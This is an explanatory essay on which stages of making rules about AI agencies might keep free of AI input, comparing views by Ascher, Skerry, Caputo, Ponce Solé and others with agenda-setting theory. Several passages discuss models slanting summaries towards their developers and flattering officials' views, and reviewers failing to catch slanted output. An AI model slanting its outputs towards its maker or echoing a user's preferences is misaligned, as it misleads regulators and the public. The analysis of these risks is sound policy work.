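# Which stages of AI rulemaking to keep free of AI input: criteria and ranking

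## The six stages of making a rule about AI

AI-assisted rulemaking is the use of artificial intelligence, chiefly large language models (programs that produce text by predicting likely next words), to prepare, write and enforce government rules. Some of those rules govern AI itself, so an agency regulating the companies that make these models may use their products for part of the work. If officials cannot keep AI out of the whole process, they have to choose which parts to do without it. Few authors have ranked the parts for AI rules. Most of the literature concerns rulemaking in general, and much of it is American.

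AI input means text, analysis, sorting or scoring from an AI system that reaches the people doing a stage of rulemaking. It counts even if an official rewrites every word, since the AI's choice of what to mention may remain. A reserved stage is one that people do without AI input.

US agencies already report many AI uses that touch on rulemaking, including tools that sort public comments and a reported Transportation Department plan to write proposed rules with Google's Gemini (Ascher, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, 2026). The UK government has a tool called Consult for sorting consultation responses. It is harder to tell how much of any given rule came from AI because, according to an abstract by the law professor Bridget Dooling, agencies do not acknowledge the use in specific rulemakings (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers,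 Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026).

### Notice and comment, and an invented rule

Most of the American material is based on notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones before issuing a final version. The procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Basic Guide to Rulemaking and SBs* (2024). EU officials follow a different sequence, set out in the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), but much of the underlying work is the same.

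Suppose a rule requires developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model to test it for dangerous capabilities before release, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. This rule is invented, but real ones have similar provisions. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. At the federal level, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations. That proposal is no longer active. It rested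 on an executive order of President Biden's that President Trump rescinded on his first day in office, according to Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The proposal's text still gives a good idea of the written record the stages produce.

### From problem to enforcement

Problem framing comes first. Agency officials decide what is wrong, whom it hurts and whether it calls for a rule. Sometimes a legislature has already decided this. More often, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an agency surveys its own area and picks priorities, prompted by accidents, petitions, lawsuits or new technology. The result is a problem statement, which a US agency may publish as an advance notice inviting early comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security framed advanced models as a matter of defence supply,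 so it explained at length why military manufacturers needed reliable models. A labour ministry would have framed the same models differently. For the invented rule, suppose staff conclude that developers release powerful models without knowing what the models can do, and that regulators hear of accidents too late. AI input here might be a chatbot's summary of research on dangerous capabilities, or software that finds patterns in thousands of incident reports. The US Food and Drug Administration tried something similar in 2016 with reports of harmful drug reactions, as Skerry recounts. The next stage starts from the definition of the problem and the aims that follow from it.

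In option generation, the same officials, usually with other departments and outside experts, list ways to reach those aims, cut the list to a few that merit analysis, and produce an options paper. The options might differ on whether developers may test their own models or must use an outside laboratory, and on whether the threshold counts computing power or revenue. The reporting deadline alone can vary widely. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* compares the 72 hours in the December 2025 text of the New York law with California's 15 days, which shrink to 24 hours if death is imminent. A chatbot could propose such options from scratch or help sort them.

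Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used AI to sort through possible measures against AI harms in the media. Members of the public had proposed the measures, and the 31 against political manipulation can be combined in just over two billion ways. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force, and a model fitted to lay people's ratings scored how much less severe and less widespread the harm then seemed. A search algorithm looked for combinations that scored high on perceived harm reduction, minus expert-rated cost, plus public support, each with its own weight. Equal weights favoured a few cheap and popular measures, while a heavier weight on harm reduction produced a long and varied list. The researchers want such simulations to support decision-makers and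 never to replace them.

In the impact assessment, economists and policy analysts estimate what each shortlisted option would cost, whom it would affect and what good it would do. A US agency must estimate the costs and benefits of any significant rule, and a White House office reviews the work. At the European Commission, the lead department writes the report, and a Regulatory Scrutiny Board normally has to give a positive opinion before the proposal can proceed. For its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security put the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. An analyst working on the invented rule might ask a language model what a round of testing costs, or how many developers will pass 10^26 operations within three years, and copy the answer into a table. The drafters receive a comparison of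 the options, often with one marked as preferred.

Legal drafting turns that option into binding text. Agency lawyers write the text and a preamble explaining the agency's reasons, and under notice and comment the agency publishes both together as the proposed rule. Small wording choices can change what the rule requires. The Bureau's draft in the Federal Register specified that one multiply-accumulate step, the basic calculation in AI training, counts as two operations. If the lawyers had counted it as one, a developer could have done roughly twice the training before having to report. The wording also determines whether the 72-hour clock starts when an incident happens, when the developer discovers it, or when the developer determines that it qualifies. A language model could write the whole first draft or only the definition of "serious incident".

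The public then comments on the proposal, typically for 30 to 60 days, and staff or contractors write consultation summaries that group the comments by topic and set out the main arguments for the officials who will decide. The preamble to the final rule includes a version of this work and the agency's replies. According to the Office of the Federal Register, an agency may not decide by counting how many people were for and against, and has to reason from the whole record. One letter with a new argument about the 72-hour deadline can therefore matter more than ten thousand copies of a form letter, and leaving it out of the summary does serious harm. Comments also often play a substantial role in later lawsuits, according to the National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*. At this stage, AI might sort the comments into themes, write a paragraph on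 each, or draft replies. Officials use the summaries to decide whether to keep, amend or drop the proposal, and any text they adopt passes to the people who enforce it.

Evaluation of compliance includes checking whether particular developers obey the rule and judging whether the rule works. Inspectors or a dedicated office do the checking. Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the office that New York's law creates to evaluate large frontier developers. This stage produces inspection findings and, perhaps every few years, an evaluation report that compares what officials expected with what happened. For the invented rule, a language model might read each developer's safety tests and score them against the legal requirements, or flag incident reports that look late. The findings then inform the first stage of the next round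 of rulemaking. The European Commission tells its staff to evaluate an existing law before revising it, and a US agency may change, remove or keep a rule based on its experience enforcing it.

### Objections to stage models

Political scientists have long objected to accounts of this kind. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, list two older rivals. In the first, which Charles Lindblom called "muddling through" in 1959, officials with little time and partial knowledge make small changes to existing policy without first settling their aims. The second treats policy as a long contest between coalitions whose members share beliefs. Fourie and colleagues replace the stages with four functions: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting. There is also no agreed number of stages. The USDA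 Agricultural Marketing Service's *Rulemaking Process* has four steps, while the European Commission lists seven questions for impact assessment alone and calls the search for answers "necessarily iterative".

The objection is right about timing. The 2024 notice in the Federal Register contained a problem statement, open questions about thresholds and reporting frequency, a burden estimate and finished legal text, all in six pages. The Bureau had also surveyed companies that January, months before it proposed anything. The stages work better as a division of labour, because a manager can still tell staff whether to use AI when they write a definition or summarise comments. But reserving a stage then has to mean keeping AI out of a kind of work whenever that work comes up, rather than for a few weeks.

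### Why a rule about AI is different

The firms that sell the strongest language models are likely to be among those that the invented rule binds, so they have a stake in its content. By contrast, Google has little stake in a pipeline safety rule that an official drafts with Gemini, though the text may still be bad. New York lawmakers passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes to scale it back after the technology industry lobbied, as Ha reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). A stake does not prove that any developer has tilted a product, but it is a reason to check. Ascher leaves open whether tools controlled by such powerful private companies should ever play a substantive part in federal policymaking.

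AI input could introduce error or slant. An error is a mistake with no consistent direction, such as an invented citation in the preamble or a comment filed under the wrong topic. Slant is a consistent lean, in this context towards AI, its developers or looser rules on them, whatever the cause. A model that drops comments at random from a summary of views on the 72-hour deadline is making errors. If it tends to shorten comments in favour of a stricter deadline, the summary is slanted, even if each sentence it produces is accurate. Errors at different stages may partly offset one another, while slant adds up. Fourie and colleagues draw a similar line between inaccuracy and bias, although they are concerned with bias against people and countries that appear little in the training data.

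A developer could slant a model on purpose, through the later rounds of training that adjust it towards preferred answers, or through standing instructions and filters added when it goes into use. Slant can also arise in training without anyone intending it. A model is more likely to reproduce what is common in the text it learned from, and as Ascher points out, the way people have written about a policy problem may shape what the model produces on it. Switching to another supplier might remove a slant that one company had inserted, but would do little about one that every model had picked up from similar text, and comparing two such models would not reveal it. The distinction between deliberate and unintended slant is not sharp, because developers also choose the training text. Language models also tend to go along with the user's views, so an official who wants a weak rule may get arguments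 for one from a model with no slant of its own.

### Three criteria for choosing

Bearing is how directly a stage's work decides what AI systems and their developers may or must do. Some work sets a duty directly, while other work only informs the people who will set it later and who may ignore it. When bearing is high, few people have a chance to correct a slanted output before it becomes an obligation or a loophole.

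Detectability is the chance that ordinary review would notice an error or slant before it affects the rule. Ordinary review means the existing checks by supervisors, lawyers, other departments and members of the public who comment. Dooling is concerned with a different question, whether anyone would notice that AI was used at all. Detectability depends heavily on how much work it takes to check an AI output compared with doing the task without AI. In Ascher's example, an agency lawyer can readily check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision but would struggle to check that it fits every relevant precedent. Ascher advises against using AI where checking takes as much effort as doing the analysis. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers detectability even where a check would be easy.

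Keeping AI out of a stage can take more money and time and reduce quality and coverage. People disagree about how large these losses are and whether they always occur. Ascher expects agencies to face a great deal of work with fewer staff and thinks current models can help. Skerry argues that properly checking an AI-built rulemaking record would probably take people longer than having experts build the record themselves. If so, excluding AI from that work would save time.

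## Five views on which stages to reserve for people

The five views draw on lawyers, advocates, policy researchers and officials who mostly had rules of every kind in mind. Only Jordan Ascher, policy counsel at Governing for Impact, states something close to a rule for choosing what to reserve for people, and he applies it to tasks rather than stages. The other views are reconstructions, and some of the people whose arguments they use would go further than the view described here, or less far.

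### Reserve the early stages

People who define a problem settle much of the answer. If the officials behind the invented rule decide the problem is that developers release models without knowing what the models can do, testing before release will look like the natural remedy. If they decide the problem is that regulators hear about accidents too late, a reporting duty may seem enough, and they may never consider testing. Political scientists make a similar argument about the agenda setter, whoever chooses the options a decision-maker picks from.

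It is also hard to change direction later. As the legal scholar Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a final US rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one. If an agency changes the rule so much that affected parties could not have anticipated the change, it must give them a new chance to comment. A commenter who asks for something that staff dropped a year earlier is therefore asking them to repeat part of the procedure.

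The other half of the case concerns the effect on officials. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* quotes Bridget Dooling: "[i]f you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Ascher worries that staff who hand intellectual work to a model may lose some of their ability to analyse. He also thinks outputs may be especially likely to go unchecked in internal work such as preparatory research, which makes up much of the early stages. And he describes "contextual drift", in which a model comes to treat the user's premise as settled. For example, an official who begins by asking how to keep reporting burdens low could end up with a problem statement that defines those burdens as the problem.

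Skerry adds the moral argument that officials make value judgments when they set the scope of a rule, including whether an activity is wrong enough to regulate. She cites the philosopher Martin Peterson, who thinks that AI can mirror human decision-making but cannot make moral decisions. She also doubts that agencies need help finding subjects for rules, because she thinks the main obstacle is corporate and political opposition to finishing the rules they have already identified. If she is right, agencies would lose little by keeping AI out of this work.

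This view would reserve problem framing and option generation. Neither Ascher nor Skerry says these stages should rank first, and Dooling's remark, taken literally, covers writing at every stage. An official thinks at least as hard about a rule's preamble as about a problem statement, so her remark supports reserving legal drafting too. Reserving these stages also protects less where a legislature has already framed the problem, as New York's did in the RAISE Act.

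AI could also broaden a problem definition that officials would otherwise have made too narrow. Ascher thinks models can explain competing views and play devil's advocate while staff develop a proposal, and Fourie and colleagues suggest using them to question human interpretations and find biases in them. How much this helps depends on when officials do it. If they ask a model to criticise a problem statement only after finishing it, they still do the first round of thinking themselves, though the stage would no longer be strictly reserved for people.

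### Reserve the legal text

Only the legal text is binding. Officials can quietly drop a bad options paper, but a company that misreads "within 72 hours" may face a penalty. People who must obey a rule can reasonably ask who chose its words and why, and a language model cannot answer to a court or a legislature.

Public Citizen has made the broadest case against rules written by AI. In her memo for the group, Skerry opposes agency use of AI at any stage, so a proposal to reserve only the text for people is narrower than hers. In a shorter, milder piece, *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, she says the group opposes the "unfettered" use of AI in making rules. The memo also recommends guardrails for agencies that use AI anyway, including disclosing which system they used and for what, testing it before use, consulting federal workers and their unions, and publishing comparisons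 with human alternatives.

Several of Skerry's objections apply most strongly to drafting. An agency is supposed to justify a rule from the rulemaking record, the body of evidence and comments it has assembled. A language model draws on everything it was trained on, and Skerry points out that this could bring in junk science or material produced to skew a rule. Reviewers would have to verify each item the model relied on and look for important evidence it had missed. Rulemaking also requires weighing things that have no price, such as clean air, and she does not think a model can make such judgments.

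In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) raises a legal concern about the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini. US courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". A rule can fail that test if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher thinks AI-generated rules may be particularly prone to these faults.

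His second argument is that opponents could challenge any AI-drafted rule, even if they found no mistake in it. Federal law requires an agency to consider the relevant factors, explain its decision, defend any model it used, respond to comments and avoid prejudging important questions. He says one could reasonably argue that an agency that merely proofreads an AI's draft has done none of this, although no court has tested the argument. To be safe, officials might need to supply about as much judgment and oversight as in an ordinary rulemaking.

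Rangone and Megale (2025) raise similar concerns in *Risks Without Rights?*, a study of how the EU AI Act treats AI in lawmaking. They warn that a badly constructed provision can heavily influence how people later interpret a law. They also argue that an official who starts from a finished text misses the exchange of views and debate over alternatives that are part of drafting. Their examples include an ordinance that ChatGPT wrote and the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre approved. They also mention amendments in Italy, which legislators often approve in batches without a compulsory impact assessment. Even so, they reject a general ban on AI in lawmaking.

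If the drafting stage is reserved for the sake of accountability, people have to write the preamble as well as the rule, since courts examine the agency's reasons. The main objection is that drafts are already the most closely read part of the process. Agency lawyers, other departments and the developers' lawyers will go through the definition of "serious incident" word by word, while hardly anyone outside the agency will see the memo that framed the problem. Fourie and colleagues think drafting may be what language models currently do best, and Ascher accepts that models can generate and sharpen prose for public documents. Officials have also always signed text that somebody else drafted. That last point is fair where the signer has worked through the text, but staff at the Transportation Department reportedly fear that their jobs will be reduced to proofreading.

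### Reserve whatever costs as much to check as to do

Ascher's test is based on how managers supervise junior employees. A good junior employee can be fast and well informed but still wrong, so someone senior reviews the work. A language model needs at least as much review, because it states factual errors confidently and has no professional accountability. Ascher concludes that agencies should not use a model's output, or even ask for it, when verification is "impracticable", meaning that it would take about as much effort as the analysis itself, or more.

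If a lawyer needs ten hours to analyse a question but only one to check a model's answer, the agency saves nine hours by using the model. If checking takes nine or ten hours, the agency saves almost nothing, and a lawyer with a deadline has a strong reason to skip the check.

Ascher's contrast between one case and all precedent shows why the effort of checking varies so much. A person can check a claim about one case by reading that decision, but checking a claim about all precedent requires searching for decisions the model may have missed, which is the original research task. In general, it is easier to check a claim about a document at hand than a claim that nothing relevant has been left out.

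Comment summaries contain many claims of the second sort, and Ascher thinks it is not yet clear whether they pass. A proposed rule can attract thousands of significant comments, and to confirm that a summary is complete, staff might have to read the record as they did before AI. To avoid this, he suggests that an agency could run the model on comments from past rulemakings and compare the results with its own earlier analysis, or check a new summary against a sample of comments it independently believes to be significant.

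Both would help, but they leave gaps. Good results on old records show how the model usually performs, but the next record may be unusual. To draw a sample of significant comments, staff must already have found some. A random sample would be easier to draw, and 400 comments are enough to estimate the share of misfiled comments to within about five percentage points, however large the record is. But if a single letter among 100,000 contains the decisive argument about the 72-hour deadline, a sample of 400 has a 0.4% chance of including it, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency fails to respond to that letter. Ascher concludes that using a model for this work might not be appropriate if verification proves impracticable.

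He attaches several conditions to the uses that pass. Agencies should demand more review, including review by senior staff, when a task directly informs the substance of a rule. They should produce no more AI text than their staff can evaluate. Users should consider asking the same question more than once, because answers vary by chance and disagreement between them reveals uncertainty. Reviewers should see the prompts, in case the person who wrote them was trying to get a particular answer. Repeating a question helps expose random error, but it does little against slant, which would appear in every answer.

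The test sorts tasks within a stage, so it does not by itself show which stages to reserve for people. The table applies it to the invented rule. The drafting row adapts Ascher's example, and the row on consultation summaries is based on his doubt about such summaries. The other rows extend his argument.

| Stage | Cheap to check | Costs about as much to check as to do |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Whether a summary of one study is accurate | Whether the summary covers all the important research on dangerous capabilities |
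| Option generation | Whether one proposed option is lawful and workable | Whether the list leaves out a serious option |
| Impact assessment | Whether the cost figures add up | Whether a forecast of how many developers will pass 10^26 operations is sound |
| Legal drafting | Whether a definition fits one court decision | Whether the rule fits all relevant precedent |
| Consultation summaries | Whether a one-line summary matches its comment | Whether the summary has left out any significant comment |
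| Evaluation of compliance | Whether a report arrived within 72 hours | Whether a developer's safety file leaves out a test it should contain |

On this view, consultation summaries are the strongest candidate for a stage reserved for people, because officials mainly want them to be complete. Option generation is the weakest candidate, because an incomplete list of options is still useful and an official can add to it.

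Skerry makes the same comparison between checking and doing, but she expects checking to be the worse option far more often. Their disagreement is partly about facts that may change. Ascher calls his analysis provisional and expects some flaws of current models to diminish. His test also depends on people doing the checking when it takes little effort, and he concedes that staff with enough time may still become complacent.

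### Reserve the judging of AI systems

Under an old legal principle, nobody should be a judge in their own cause. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case, and nobody has to show that the judge would have been unfair. The situation looks similar when an agency uses a developer's model to score that developer's safety tests, because the developer has a stake in the result and controls the tool. Someone who applies this principle would reserve compliance evaluation for people, along with any other work in which officials assess what AI systems do.

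This application to AI is a reconstruction. The two closest legal ideas, one from southern Europe and one from the United States, are justified mainly on other grounds.

The European idea is the "reserve of humanity", which Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, defines as a human decision to exclude AI from certain areas because its use there would be inappropriate under the rule of law. Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, uses discretion as the test, meaning that the law leaves a choice open and an official has to make a value judgment. He thinks such choices need human empathy and abductive reasoning (inferring a likely explanation from incomplete facts), which he says current AI lacks. Until that changes, he would bar AI from making discretionary decisions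 on its own, but he would let it support a person who makes them and decide alone where the law leaves no room for judgment.

Some legal texts already draw such a line. German law allows a fully automated administrative act only if a statute permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment. Catalan law limits automation to acts that officials can program from objective criteria. Spain's non-binding 2021 Charter of Digital Rights reserves discretionary decisions for people unless other rules provide for automation with adequate safeguards. The EU AI Act does not use the distinction, and not all Spanish scholars accept it. Ponce Solé cites Huergo, who sees no difficulty in principle with using statistical AI where an authority has discretion.

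Italian writers put more weight on control over the result. Caputi Jambrenghi (2024), in *Spunti di riflessione su intelligenza artificiale e decisione amministrativa*, describes a right to a reserve of humanity inside automated procedures, which lets a person check, validate or refute the automated decision. Rossa, in *Note sul principio di non esclusività algoritmica*, links the reserve to the principle that an algorithm should not be the sole basis of a decision, and traces that principle into Italy's AI law. Gallone (2024), in *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell'IA Act*, extends the reserve to judicial decisions, where he sees a danger of automation bias. A Spanish article closer to rulemaking, *Inteligencia artificial, poder normativo y bien común en la Unión Europea*, defends an "irreducible core of human decision-making" on grounds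 of human dignity and the common good.

The American category, "inherently governmental functions", limits what the government may hand to contractors. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. A White House memorandum of 2009 described the line between such work and ordinary commercial work as blurred, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Congress had asked for a "single consistent definition", according to the Congressional Research Service (2011). The policy letter that followed also covers functions "closely associated" with inherently governmental ones, but lists examples of these without defining them.

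When applied to AI, the Spanish test depends on whether the law leaves a choice open, while the American test depends on who performs the function. It is reasonable to compare an agency that uses a commercial model to one that hires a contractor, but the comparison does not settle how the American test applies when an employee signs a model's draft. The same uncertainty arises with work by human contractors, which is why the category of closely associated functions exists.

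Ponce Solé's test would split the evaluation of compliance with the invented rule in two. Software alone could determine whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours, provided the rule specifies exactly when the 72 hours begin. A person would have to decide whether a developer's testing was adequate, but could read an AI system's assessment first. That assessment is AI input, so the stage would not be reserved in the sense used here. The other five stages would not be reserved either.

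One part of Ponce Solé's argument comes close to the principle that no one should judge their own cause. He compares the reserve of humanity with the Spanish rule that reserves certain public powers for career civil servants. That rule exists because their legal status protects their impartiality and helps them resist pressure from politicians and private lobbies. An agency gets no such protection from a model whose developer it regulates. Impartiality is a better reason than empathy to reserve the judging of AI systems for people, because it would still hold if models became excellent at reasoning about people.

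But the principle may not require reserving a stage for people. When a judge steps aside, another judge takes the case. An agency could likewise use a model from a company that the rule does not cover, or one that the government built. That would remove the direct conflict of interest, but not any bias that all models share. A competitor's model would be an awkward substitute, since the competitor has a stake in how loosely the agency reads the rule and how strictly it treats the rival.

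### Reserve no stage

People who take this view care less about where AI comes in than about whether somebody competent remains responsible for the result. Fourie and colleagues' CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) are a short version of the idea.

Control means that officials choose what to use a model for and whose infrastructure it runs on, and can still work without it. Rigour means that they check its output against original sources before relying on it. Accountability means that the institution names a person who answers for each decision to which the model contributed. Fairness means that officials ask whom the model has under-represented and look elsewhere for the missing material. Transparency means that they disclose where and how they used the model, in more detail as its role moves from polishing language to contributing substance.

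Fourie and colleagues think that nobody can be meaningfully accountable unless the principles of control and rigour are already in place, and that disclosure supports a policy's legitimacy only if the other four principles have been applied first. Following their own advice, they disclose in a closing note that a language model helped to collect and synthesise sources, drafted their summary table and assisted with the final edit. "Reserve no stage" is a reconstruction of what their principles permit. They do not say that officials should use AI at every stage, and control includes the choice not to use a model at all.

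Caputo's programme is more ambitious and starts from the slowness of American rulemaking. His example is a revision of the air quality standard for fine particles, in which the agency took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. He argues that agencies need expertise to govern complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public cannot follow the expert reasoning, so they check the procedure instead. Each new procedure then makes government harder to understand.

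Caputo thinks AI could reduce the work of understanding a rulemaking. An agency could publish plain explanations of a proposal with links to the evidence, and congressional staff could query the record directly. Software could group comments by the issues they raise, so that the agency replies to each issue. The agency would treat form letters as evidence of how widely people hold a view, but not as independent technical evidence. Caputo expects the agency to understand public opinion at least as well this way as it does from human summaries. Ascher is much less sure, and the whole case for using AI on comments depends on which of them is right.

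Caputo would govern these uses through three changes in law. First, an agency would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record of any action that relies on an AI system. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, data, test results, monitoring and changes over time, the officials responsible for it, and anything the vendor refuses to disclose. Second, if an update significantly changed the system's behaviour, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. For example, after an update to a model that scores developers' safety tests, far more of the tests might pass, so developers would face an easier standard even though the wording of the rule was the same.

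The third change is "deference to audit". If an agency had documented and tested its system and had it independently verified, a court would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed. Courts would be more sceptical of an agency without such an audit. Caputo admits that the government bodies that might do the auditing would need more technical capacity than they have.

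Caputo does reserve some decisions for people. AI may help to show who gains and who loses from a choice between competing values, but it should not make the choice. Otherwise, software that appears neutral can conceal a moral decision, which he calls "values laundering". The invented rule includes such choices, for example how long a delay to a useful product is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. Caputo would let the officials who decide receive AI input, so he reserves the decision for people but does not keep the whole stage free of AI.

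Rangone and Megale also prefer safeguards to bans, and they come nearest to sorting the stages. They call a use "core" if it is directly part of the decision-making, as drafting and the analysis of consultation responses are. Impact assessment is "quasi-core" because it can heavily influence a decision without compelling it. Translation and transcription are "ancillary", and they think a public register of uses could be enough for these. For core uses they want human intervention, disclosure, public data sets and a preference for open-source tools. They count consultation analysis as core because poor clustering can make a minority opinion look like the majority's. This is unusual, since sorting comments can look like clerical work. They use the categories to decide which safeguards apply, not which work to reserve for people, and they are writing about laws and rules in general.

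Officials who promote AI tools tend to give more practical reasons. The White House budget office's April 2025 memo M-25-21 promotes responsible AI use across the US government to drive innovation and economic growth, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Transportation Department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, reportedly said that his department wants rules that are "good enough". This position is weaker than those of Caputo and of Fourie and colleagues, which both require a person to do serious checking.

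Reviewers may just approve what they see, which is the obvious weakness of relying on review. Rangone and Megale warn that human oversight does not by itself prevent false outputs, because people rely on the system too much. Caputo proposes unusually concrete remedies. He would audit reviewers at random, record how often they override the system, look for approvals that come too fast for anyone to have read the material, and require written reasons for the most important decisions. These checks would expose a lazy reviewer but would help less when a careful reviewer approves a slanted summary because every sentence in it is accurate.

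### Where the views part

People disagree partly about which stage most affects the outcome. Those who would reserve problem framing believe that a rule's direction is set early, while those who would reserve the text believe that much remains open until the lawyers write the definitions. Either can be right, depending on the rule. For example, when a statute already specifies the problem, the deadline and the companies it covers, there is less left to decide in framing, so the wording matters more.

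Some views depend more than others on whether AI systems are biased towards AI and its developers. Ascher's test would be sound even if every model were impartial, because random errors are enough to justify checking. The principle that no one should judge their own cause doesn't require proof of bias, but without any bias it would mostly protect appearances. A bias shared by every supplier's systems would most weaken the view that no stage needs reserving. Checking against original sources catches an invented study, but is much less likely to catch a consistent tendency to choose studies that favour developers.

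People also disagree about whether reviewers would notice. The arguments of Caputo and of Fourie and colleagues work only if reviewers would, at least with training, audits and enough time. Skerry doubts it for almost every use. Ascher thinks it depends on the task, which is why his test produces such a mixed list.

Skerry and Caputo disagree about what is lost when agencies don't use AI. Skerry thinks agencies would often lose nothing, because checking the AI's work would use up the time saved. Caputo thinks that without AI, government will stay slow and hard to understand, which already harms the public. They probably disagree most about rules that draw hundreds of thousands of comments. Agencies cannot read all of those closely, so without AI they may summarise only the comments from organisations with good lawyers.

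Finally, everyone who would reserve a particular stage for people has to assume that officials can keep AI input out of it. Staff who frame a problem without AI may still rely on enforcement findings that a model compiled in the previous round, or on a consultant's report that a chatbot largely wrote. A lawyer who drafts every word by hand may be implementing an option that a model ranked first. If AI input passes this easily from one stage to the next, an agency that reserves a single stage also has to control what its staff read while working on it.

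## How directly each stage decides what AI systems may do

People who would reserve the early stages for humans assume that whoever defines the problem and lists the options decides most of what the rule says. Decades of research on this kind of influence in economics and political science supports the assumption under some conditions and weakens it under others.

### The adviser who writes the only proposal

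The standard model of an agenda setter comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which was written with local referendums in mind. A school board proposes a budget, and residents can only vote for or against it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level that the law usually fixes in advance. Romer and Rosenthal assume the board wants the largest budget it can get. Because nobody else can make a proposal, the board can ask for more than most voters would like, as long as a majority prefers its figure to the fall-back.

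The same logic applies to one official and one adviser. Suppose the strictness of AI law is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and current law is at 20. The official wants 60, but the adviser wants 30 and writes the only proposal. The adviser proposes 30. The official accepts because 30 is closer to 60 than current law is, so the law ends up half as strict as the official wanted.

This official would accept anything from 20 to 100, because every point in that range is at least as close to 60 as current law is. If current law were stricter, at 50, the official would accept only proposals between 50 and 70, and the adviser could do no better than leave the law alone. With no law at all, the official would accept any proposal on the scale. Romer and Rosenthal find the same pattern in budgets. In their example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the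 more voters will agree to spend on the new one. Rules about AI often deal with matters that no earlier rule covered, so an adviser on them has a wider range of acceptable proposals to choose from than an adviser on a long-standing pipeline code.

The adviser's power depends on being the only one who makes proposals. If a member of staff writes a second option at 60, the official takes it, and what the adviser wants no longer matters. A weaker human option also helps, because if the best staff can write is 45, the official will still turn down anything looser. So an agency might get much of the benefit of reserving option generation for people by having them write one serious option before anyone consults a model. But somebody has to realise that 60 is possible, and staff who have only seen options between 20 and 35 may not.

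An adviser who can make several proposals in a row may have more power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which the agenda setter adapts each new proposal to the result of the previous votes. She gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting policy, even though the legislators are sophisticated voters. But she needs several voters who want different things, so that she can form a new majority for each step. A single official with settled aims would refuse any step away from them, so the result is more worrying for a board or a parliament than for one official with a chatbot.

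An AI tool can also control the list of options without writing any of them. In the simulation by Barnett and colleagues, members of the public wrote the measures, but the researchers rated each measure's cost from 1 to 3, or gave it a 4 if even one rater thought it legally or technically unworkable. Legal action against news organisations that spread fake news got a 4. The raters agreed only moderately, so a different panel could have given high ratings to different measures, and the algorithm would then have favoured different combinations. An agency that let a model do the rating would give the model part of the agenda setter's job.

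### Questions that nobody asks

Problem framing comes before the stage in the scale example, where the official already knows what she wants and everyone agrees on the subject. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that very few people take part in choosing the alternatives that politics is about. *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) repeats his warning that such narrow participation reinforces a political system's existing biases. It also quotes Robert Dahl, who guessed that the magazine publisher Henry Luce had a thousand or ten thousand times more control over the alternatives at a national election than Dahl did. A company whose model summarises the research for dozens of agencies could end up with similar control over the alternatives they consider.

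Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave the idea its best-known form in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). People exercise power openly when they win a decision, but they also exercise it when they maintain values and procedures that stop an issue from coming to a decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz called this "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues.

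For the invented rule, a problem statement about untested capabilities might leave out whether the agency should be able to stop a release, or whether developers should carry insurance. If nobody raised these ideas, the record would contain no decision to reject them that a court or a journalist could question. The 1962 paper also allows for people who dominate without knowing it, because nobody has seriously challenged them. This is relevant to AI because a slant that comes from training data may have no author.

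Steven Lukes later added a third kind of power, which SLCC Pressbooks' *The Nature of Political Power* calls preference shaping. It leads people to want what suits somebody else. On the scale from 0 to 100, the adviser would move the official's own aim from 60 to 30. The official would then reject a human-written option at 60, so adding options to a slanted list wouldn't correct a slanted idea of what the rule is for. This is a reason to treat problem framing and option generation separately.

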